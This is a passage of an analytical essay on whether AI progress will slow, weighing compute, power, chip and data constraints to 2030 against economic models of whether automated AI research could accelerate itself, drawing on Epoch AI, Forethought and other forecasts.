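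Dan Fu answered him a week later. Fu is a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing services and so has a stake in the question. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. He argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that systems answering users often use less than 10%. He added that existing models were trained on old hardware, because clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips had not yet produced any models.

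The unused capacity leaves only limited room for growth. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100%, which no one expects, would increase usable compute fivefold, equal to one year of growth at the rate in the worked example. Some of the capacity may also be unused because processors are waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes.

Fu's point about old hardware has held up better. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Astra made the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath described earlier. The Next Web (2026) reports that Huang also said 400,000 GPUs would come next, and notes that Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and has not yet booked the revenue from those chips. Dettmers's deadline has not passed, but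 so far models trained on newer hardware have kept improving.

Dettmers's claim about 2018 is hard to reconcile with falling prices. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute has historically fallen about 30% a year as chips became more efficient. Dettmers could attribute the recent part of that fall to one-off improvements, in which case it should soon stop. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a much higher ceiling, estimated in 2020 by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expected compute to become about a million times cheaper before its price levels off. That would take some 40 years if compute became 1.4 times cheaper each year. Even if Dettmers is right about individual chips, developers can buy more of them, so growth in compute would then depend on money and supply.

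### What the world could supply by 2030

The most detailed estimates of supply come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It examined four constraints:

- **Power:** whether a developer could get enough electricity for one training run.
- **Chips:** whether manufacturers could make enough of them.
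- **Data:** whether there would be enough material to train on.
- **Latency:** whether a run could finish in a reasonable time, since each round of adjustments to a model depends on the one before, and adding chips cannot remove every delay.

It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The Decoder reports that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

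Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, similarly finds that growth in training and inference compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue to 2030, and probably will. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and a shortage of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

Training runs can keep growing as forecast only if developers secure far more electricity. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. That is 13 to 53 times the power needed by xAI's Colossus, the data centre built to train Grok 3, which was about 0.3 gigawatts.

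Construction time may slow growth in compute even where money and power are available. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says a data centre of more than a gigawatt usually takes years. Its examples include a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, where expansion is planned to take two years, and Meta's Hyperion, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, where it is planned to take four to five. If each tenfold increase in compute takes longer to build than the last, annual growth must slow. That would conflict with the forecast of steady growth to 2030, although a developer could avoid some of the delay by spreading one training run over several sites.

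### Running out of text

By the Chinchilla equation, optimal training with 10,000 times more compute requires roughly 150 times more text, and the supply of good writing does not grow nearly that fast. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another forum post, text may already be running short for models trained with 2026 levels of compute, and will probably be badly short for those trained with 2028 to 2030 levels.

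The 2023 essay *Will scaling work?* stages a debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic says that developers have 100,000 times too little data. He grants that images, repeated use of the same text and more efficient algorithms would help, but says they could not supply an exponential increase. He also doubts that models can generate useful training material for themselves.

That doubt has proved wrong in mathematics and programming, because models in those fields learn from their own attempts. It still applies in fields where no computer can tell a good answer from a bad one. A shortage of text would therefore make progress more uneven before stopping it altogether.

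### Which shortage comes first

In late 2026 the supply of chips seems to be the tightest constraint. In the spring, Todd reported that the price of compute had risen 30% in four months, after a long decline. In November Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Yet compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold over a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If capacity grows more slowly than training compute used to, developers can maintain the earlier pace only by devoting a larger share of their chips to training or by outbidding other buyers.

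Software and chip design are making up part of the difference. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, so each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Money does not seem to be the limit yet. Todd estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. He thought Anthropic could not sustain its even faster growth of early 2026 because it did not have enough compute to serve its customers. That shortage gives investors good reason to pay for more chips.

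But money could become the limit within a few years. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If that grew fourfold each year, it would reach $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion in late 2029. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast to pay for it. Large new sites also take years to build, so companies must commit to the power they will use in 2029 well before they know whether they will have the revenue to pay for it.

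A financial crash would slow progress without reversing it. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* optimistically projects that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times the compute of those in use now, and estimates that a bursting bubble might cut this by up to a factor of three. That would still leave an increase of roughly 70-fold or more.

### What a slowdown would look like

The time needed for a 100-fold increase in training compute, about one step in the old GPT series, depends heavily on the growth rate:

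| Yearly growth in training compute | Years for a 100-fold increase | What the rate corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.9 | The worked example |
| 4-fold | 3.3 | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the trend |
| 2.6-fold | 4.8 | Recent growth in compute capacity |
| 1.4-fold | 13.7 | Cheaper chips only, with flat spending |

A shortage of chips and a shortage of money would both slow this growth, but with opposite effects on the price of compute. If chips are scarce, rental prices rise while AI companies' revenue keeps growing. If investors pull back, prices fall and some data centres stand partly idle. The price rise in early 2026 fits a shortage of chips, though four months is too short to establish a trend.

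Test scores would show the slowdown later and less clearly. Models lag behind hardware, as Fu says, so a pause in building data centres might take a year or more to affect them. One unusually large training run can also hide a slowdown for a while. Todd suggests that such a run may explain the strong results of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. Anthropic may not be able to repeat such an increase soon.

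Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute. If chips account for a factor of 1.4 in Epoch AI's 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in costs, software accounts for about 3.6 to 7. But that estimate measures how cheaply developers can reproduce an existing ability, and part of the saving comes from distilling larger models that somebody first had to pay for. It therefore doesn't show that progress would hardly suffer if spending stopped growing. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips could slow the software work. The clearest sign of a real slowdown would be that the best models stopped improving at a fixed cost per task, especially on work that a computer cannot check, even while their highest scores continued to rise.

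## Whether research by AI would feed on itself

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI systems could keep improving their own software. Each improvement would let the same chips do more research, which would lead to further improvements. But improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress would keep accelerating only if research effort grew fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. People who fear such a runaway accept this framing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", identifies the returns from reinvesting intelligence as the key issue.

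### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones, an economist, introduced in 1995. For AI software it looks like this:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency. If it doubles, a developer can train a model of the same ability with half the compute. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets overall productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. With the same researchers, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by about a quarter at β = 0.4 and by nearly half at β = 0.9.

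The condition for a runaway takes four steps to derive:

1. Divide both sides by A. Efficiency then grows at the rate c · R^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises.
2. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R is proportional to A.
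3. Put A in place of R. The growth rate becomes c · A^(λ − β), with a new constant c.
4. This rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means that r = λ/β must exceed 1.

The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Step 2 assumes that a reduction in the compute needed to train a model brings an equal reduction in the compute needed to run it. The two usually go together, because smaller models need less compute for both, but they can differ.

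Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months. The equation then gives these results:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| Time for a thousandfold gain | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

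The constant c affects how fast progress is but not whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same result with a similar model. Software progress can therefore be very fast without feeding on itself, and it can start feeding on itself before anyone notices an acceleration. In that paper's model, an industry whose companies share their improvements can pass the threshold even if no company does so alone.

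With r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into just under four years, after which the equation gives infinite efficiency. Real software has limits, so the equation must fail before then. Ord adds another reason for caution, which is that each gain takes time to begin producing the next. He shows that growth can head for infinity in a finite time only if this delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took three months, each model could bring a bigger gain than the last, but no finite number of models would bring an infinite gain. Growth could still be faster than exponential, a possibility that Ord thinks others have neglected.

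### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of several fields with the research effort behind it. Thorstad uses their best-known case, Moore's law, which says that chip capacity doubles about every two years. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept that pace only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital.

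Thorstad finds the same pattern in drug and agricultural research. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are smarter and live deeper.

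This is good evidence that β is above zero. But ruling out a runaway requires β to be larger than λ, and the chip example suggests the opposite. In the 43 years to 2014, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort grew about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in capacity by the doublings in effort gives an r of about 5. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers, Moore's law would have accelerated. It held steady because the researchers were people, whose numbers grew far more slowly than chip capacity.

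The value of r may be unusually high for chips. For the United States economy as a whole, the estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply an r of about 0.3. Even if ideas generally get harder to find, a runaway could therefore be possible in some fields and not in others, so researchers need to measure r for AI software specifically.

Thorstad has four other reasons for doubt. An intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, so he asks for extraordinary evidence. A single step that resists improvement could hold up the rest. Physical limits and scarce resources could slow growth. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Hardware that doubles every two years grows 33 million-fold in fifty years, but it is hard to believe that machines became 33 million times as intelligent.

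The argument from hardware is good against the expectation that better chips and code will automatically produce a mind thousands of times cleverer than a person. It is less effective against the research equation, which requires only that the same chips produce more research. Extra copies of a model might do that without being any cleverer. Likewise, Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is fair when the claim is that intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude, but the claim that several years of progress could fit into one is much more modest and needs less evidence.

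A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, uses chess to show how returns could diminish. If designing machines is like playing chess, a system's rate of improvement might rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time T would then grow like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The author, who has studied how difficult different problems are for computers, says nobody knows whether machine design is like this but finds it very plausible. This is a reasonable answer to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't establish how likely one is.

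Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, made a broader case in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that what a mind can achieve depends on its surroundings and on the tools and knowledge of its civilisation, so improving the mind alone would soon stop helping. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which produces better instruments and methods for further research. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear.

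The comparison with science depends on the unit of measurement. If research effort grows exponentially, the equation predicts that efficiency will too, whatever the value of r. On a scale that adds one point for every doubling, that growth is a straight line, so linear progress on such a scale can't show that r is below 1. Linear progress would count against a runaway only if it were measured in efficiency itself rather than its logarithm. Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to answer with an equation, and it has more to do with what a brilliant system could do in the world than with whether it could write better training code.

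Other AI researchers expect a great deal from AI but doubt that AI research will cause runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) predicts at least a year of rapid progress, partly because superhuman coding assistants are making very difficult technical problems approachable, but he does not think this will lead to a fast takeoff. A small survey suggests that his view is not the usual one among specialists. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. However, someone who thinks r is probably below 1 might agree that this is possible.

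### Estimates of r for software

Estimating r requires a record of how much effort went into a field and how much more efficient the field became. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then at Epoch AI, survey ways of fitting Jones's equation to such records and try them on cases from economy-wide productivity to software. Among their software estimates, r is below 1 for computer chess and above 1 for image recognition. They stress that the method needs more testing against data.

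It is hard to estimate r partly because it is unclear what counts as effort. A field that doubles its staff but not its computing budget has less than doubled its input. If an estimate leaves out the growth in computing budgets, it understates the growth in effort and makes r look too high.

Steady growth also makes it impossible to estimate λ and β separately. When effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, which gives only the ratio of λ to β. An r of 1.5 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, in which case each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, or from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, in which case it takes 0.93 times as long. Both pairs produce a runaway, but with the second pair growth accelerates much more slowly.

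The main reply to sceptics such as Thorstad comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In a 2025 report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns to software research may be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI can do all the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then modelled how far this acceleration would go in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They let r start anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and accounted for how much further software can improve. They estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would.

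That range runs from progress that soon fizzles out to progress that accelerates explosively, so the percentages mostly reflect uncertainty about r. The Forethought papers don't independently confirm Epoch AI's work, because they draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and his colleagues at Epoch AI. The case for an r above 1 is reasonable, but it rests on a few data sets, most of them about software other than language models.

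An r below 1 would not rule out a burst of progress, however. Research effort may jump when AI takes over the research, because a developer can run far more automated researchers than it could hire. An unfavourable case would be λ = 0.6 and β = 0.9. If automation then multiplies research effort by 100, progress speeds up about 16-fold at first (100^0.6) and slows with every doubling of efficiency. Efficiency that used to double twice a year would double about ten times in the first year, which is five years of progress at the old pace. Growth would return to the old pace only after about 13 doublings. The calculation assumes that effort can rise a hundredfold without more chips for experiments, which many critics doubt.

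Each round in a burst like this takes longer than the last, so it is not strictly an intelligence explosion, but governments and rival companies would hardly notice the difference during the first year. Critics who show that r is below 1 have therefore ruled out an explosion but not a burst. To rule out a burst, they also need an argument about how large the jump in research effort would be.

### The loop in 2026

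AI does not yet do all the research, so r alone cannot tell anyone whether progress already feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, deal with the mixed case. The nine economists, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

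- **Returns to research.** They set r at about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of better software on ability.** They put this at 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
- **The effect of ability on research effort.** This is the proportional increase in effort that one more ECI point brings, and almost no direct evidence exists for it.

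Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, a model one point better on the ECI would have to raise research effort by about 15% to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. The threshold is less arbitrary than it looks, because at 15% per point, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, as step 2 of the derivation assumed.

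To estimate the current gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a doubling of software efficiency now raises research effort by only about 50%. For the rate to reach 15% per point, the reported gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

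Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion safer. But it also depends on r, and estimates of how fast software efficiency grows vary widely. Here is how the threshold moves if research effort triples each year and everything else stays the same:

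| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, the figure in the main calculation | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, would put the threshold below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for the recent past, which would reverse the conclusion. Ho's figure may be too high for this purpose if research inputs have lately grown more than threefold a year, or if part of the gain came from buying better data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers can do some of that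 work only once, such as filtering the text for pretraining, but AI systems might be able to automate other parts, such as designing tasks for reinforcement learning.

### What full automation would change

The effect of ability on research effort should increase as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues break this effect into two factors. The first is how many extra copies of a model would be as useful as a one-point gain in ECI. Older estimates imply about 16% to 35% more copies. The second is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models rather than paying people or running experiments.

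If one point is worth 35% more copies, the loop becomes self-sustaining once running AI models accounts for just over half of all research spending. If it is worth 16%, the loop is not quite self-sustaining even when that share reaches 100%. On these numbers, it is a close call whether fully automated research would sustain itself, and the numbers are weak because they combine two separate studies of different tasks and older models.

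In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started below 1%. Such growth strengthens the loop, but it also means that research effort is rising faster than before. Efficiency would then have to grow faster too for r to stay at 1, so an estimate of r based on earlier growth rates could be out of date.

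Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to be much better at improvements that a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster on the same chip, than at other kinds. Many such gains have a low ceiling, since a program can't use more than the chip's full capacity. AI agents left to improve an algorithm on their own may find the easy gains quickly and then stall. The result could be a growth spurt, in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then weakens.

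Progress might also accelerate itself in only a narrow set of abilities. The loop depends on AI systems getting better at AI research, which might bring rapid gains in programming and mathematics without comparable gains in medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would not directly produce superhuman AI, but the narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from much less data, and the system's advantage would then spread to other fields.

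### Naam's claim that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, estimates that the loop is much weaker. In September 2026 he wrote that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI eventually to improve itself without human help, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

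On the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. But they also note that human work is only part of research, and accounting for this removes most of the difference from Naam's range. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI makes that third four times as productive and does nothing for the rest, total research effort rises about 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)), or 3% per ECI point over the 16 points, and the loop would need to be 5.3 times stronger. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop would need to be about 10.7 times stronger. Naam's range is entirely reasonable as a description of research in 2026.

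Naam also argues that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research and coding, but his figure supports that claim only under stronger assumptions. With r at 1 and the values for extra copies given above, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak implies that running AI models makes up only about 5% to 20% of research spending. That could be true if experiments made up nearly all the rest. Otherwise, replacing the human researchers with AI would supply much of the missing strength, and a loop that looks far too weak today could come close to the threshold. Naam's estimate is therefore better evidence that no runaway has started than that one won't start later.

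Naam's follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, supports the more pessimistic reading of λ. He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones, and that the gains sometimes stop altogether. Copies of one model may all get stuck at the same place because they lack the differences in training and outlook that people have. If so, λ is lower for AIs doing research than for human researchers, and every r estimated from human research is too high. He grants that there are fewer experiments on this than he would like.

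### Whether the estimates can be compared

Some of these figures are estimates of r, and others describe the strength of the whole loop, which is r multiplied by how much research effort responds to better software. A loop with a strength of 1 only just sustains itself.

| Source | What the figure measures | Value | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and co-authors, chips | r | About 5 | People |
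| Bloom and co-authors, US economy | r | About 0.3 | People |
| Erdil and colleagues, software | r | On both sides of 1 | People |
| Davidson and Houlden, AI software | r | 0.4 to 3.6 | AI alone |
| Cunningham and colleagues, AI software | r | About 1 | Mostly people |
| Cunningham and colleagues, AI software | Strength of the loop | About 0.6 | People with AI's help |
| Naam, AI software | Strength of the loop | About 0.1 to 0.2 | AI, with or without people |

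An r of 1.2 and a loop strength of 0.6 do not contradict each other. Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after AI has taken over the research, when effort rises in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues mostly describe a period in which people still did most of the research. One could conclude from both figures that progress does not yet feed on itself but would after full automation.

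The estimates of r for AI software can be compared with each other, but they share a weakness. Both groups take the returns that human researchers achieved with growing compute and apply them to AI researchers working with a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that recent algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from building bigger models, and that part would disappear if compute stopped growing.

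Better data could narrow the range considerably, and AI companies already have much of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and how much compute it now takes to reach a given level of ability. The ideal test would randomly give some research teams more capable models than others and compare what the teams achieve.

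### Money as part of the loop

All the calculations so far hold compute fixed to test whether software progress could accelerate on its own. In practice, a company with a better model earns or raises more money and buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops need to add only 0.4 for progress to keep accelerating. The economic loops work more slowly, and the limits on chips, power and money from the previous section apply to them.

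The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion in their review of research on economic growth. They find that machines able to do all the work of production, including making more machines, would raise economic growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. So even if critics are right that software improvements alone cannot produce runaway progress, AI progress as a whole might still accelerate.

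The same distinction matters for interpreting faster progress. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Some critics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown even faster. If spending explains the speed-up, the speed-up will end when spending levels off, whereas a self-sustaining software loop would keep progress accelerating on developers' existing chips.

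## Whether the slowest step would hold back automated research

Because a software loop has to run on the chips a developer already has, critics can object to claims of rapid growth without relying on diminishing returns. Even if good ideas stayed as easy to find as they are now, someone would still have to test them, which takes compute, time and judgement about what is worth testing. A developer who runs a million AI researchers instead of a thousand does not get a thousand times more of any of these.

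### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a simple rule for such cases, Amdahl's law, which they name after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A research project might take 100 days, with 90 spent on thinking and coding and 10 on waiting for a training run. If AI did the thinking and coding 100 times faster, the 90 days would shrink to 0.9 and the project would take 10.9 days, making it about 9.2 times faster overall. An infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.9 days, making the project 10 times faster.

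In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Dwarkesh Patel expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work each week as a person, because it works ten times faster and never stops. If half of a project's time is spent on experiments that the AI cannot shorten, speeding up the other half 50-fold makes the whole project less than twice as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of the job stay the same. A team with almost unlimited help might plan its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, so the law may understate the gain.

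### How far labour can replace compute

Economists use a formula that allows for such changes. With K for the compute available for experiments and L for research labour, human or automated, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research input, and it takes the place of research effort (R) in the previous section's equation. K and L both start at 1, so Y does too. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and Y has a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) however much labour a developer adds. If ρ is zero or more, there is no ceiling. This is how many times Y grows when labour increases and compute stays at 1:

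| ρ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Unlimited labour can at most double research input if ρ is −1, but can multiply it by up to 32 if ρ is −0.2. Much of the dispute is therefore about the value of ρ, which nobody has measured well.

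Epoch AI took a value for ρ of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that a software runaway would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the exact value makes little difference to the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour, and the bottleneck matters only later. It could stop a runaway without preventing the burst of progress described in the previous section.

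Davidson reaches his range for ρ largely by working backwards from how much he thinks research could speed up. He asks how much faster AI software would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined the effort today, with no new chips. He finds a maximum of less than ten times the present speed implausible, so he rules out values of ρ below about −0.3. He has discussed with AI researchers what so much labour could do, but the answer is still a guess, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

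The formula's equal weights also favour his side. If companies divide their money efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025) put compute's share at about two thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 2 to 1.5 at ρ = −1.

A large share for compute weakens the case for runaway progress even where there is no ceiling. At ρ = 0 and with compute fixed, research input grows only as the cube root of labour (L^⅓). Ho and Whitfill point out that this cuts the effective returns to research to a third, so r would have to exceed 3 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of 1.2 would fall to an effective 0.4. This correction does not depend on a pessimistic view of ρ, but it does assume that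 better software leaves the number of useful experiments unchanged, which Davidson disputes.

### An attempt to measure it

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They express substitutability as an elasticity, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

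They first work out what each case implies if AI fully replaces human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, a runaway requires r above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, a runaway requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers alone would already be enough to set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

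To estimate σ, they use the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should respond by using far more compute per employee if compute and researchers are good substitutes, but hardly any more if they are poor ones.

Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways. In the first, the input is simply the amount of research compute. In the second, it is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, so a company whose models grow as fast as its compute gains nothing. They repeated both calculations on different data:

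| Data | σ, amount of compute | σ, number of near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first method suggests that labour easily replaces compute, while the second suggests that it cannot do so at all. The second method's main estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

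Whitfill and Wu describe the results in the bottom row as qualitatively similar to the others, but the estimate of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while the others are above it. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1. If it were correct, ρ would be about −0.12, and research input could rise to at most roughly 30 to 300 times its starting level, depending on the weight of compute.

Neither method deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second method, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fit, which makes the close fit less impressive. Their staff counts include people who do no research,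 and many of their wage figures are estimates.

OpenAI's hiring is another reason to doubt the extreme result. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that the company's staff more than doubled each year from 2022 to 2025. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same and labour could not replace them at all, the additional researchers would have been useless. Some of the new staff worked on products, but OpenAI is unlikely to have kept hiring researchers who contributed nothing. Labour and frontier experiments may well be imperfect complements.

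### Can researchers make do with smaller experiments?

Which method is more accurate depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought argues that the real input is experiments rather than compute, and that each gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs would then grow together, and no fixed input would hold back the loop. Sceptics reply that developers also use the efficiency gains to improve their best models, so experiments close to the frontier remain as scarce as before.

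Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for the drop in possible experiments.

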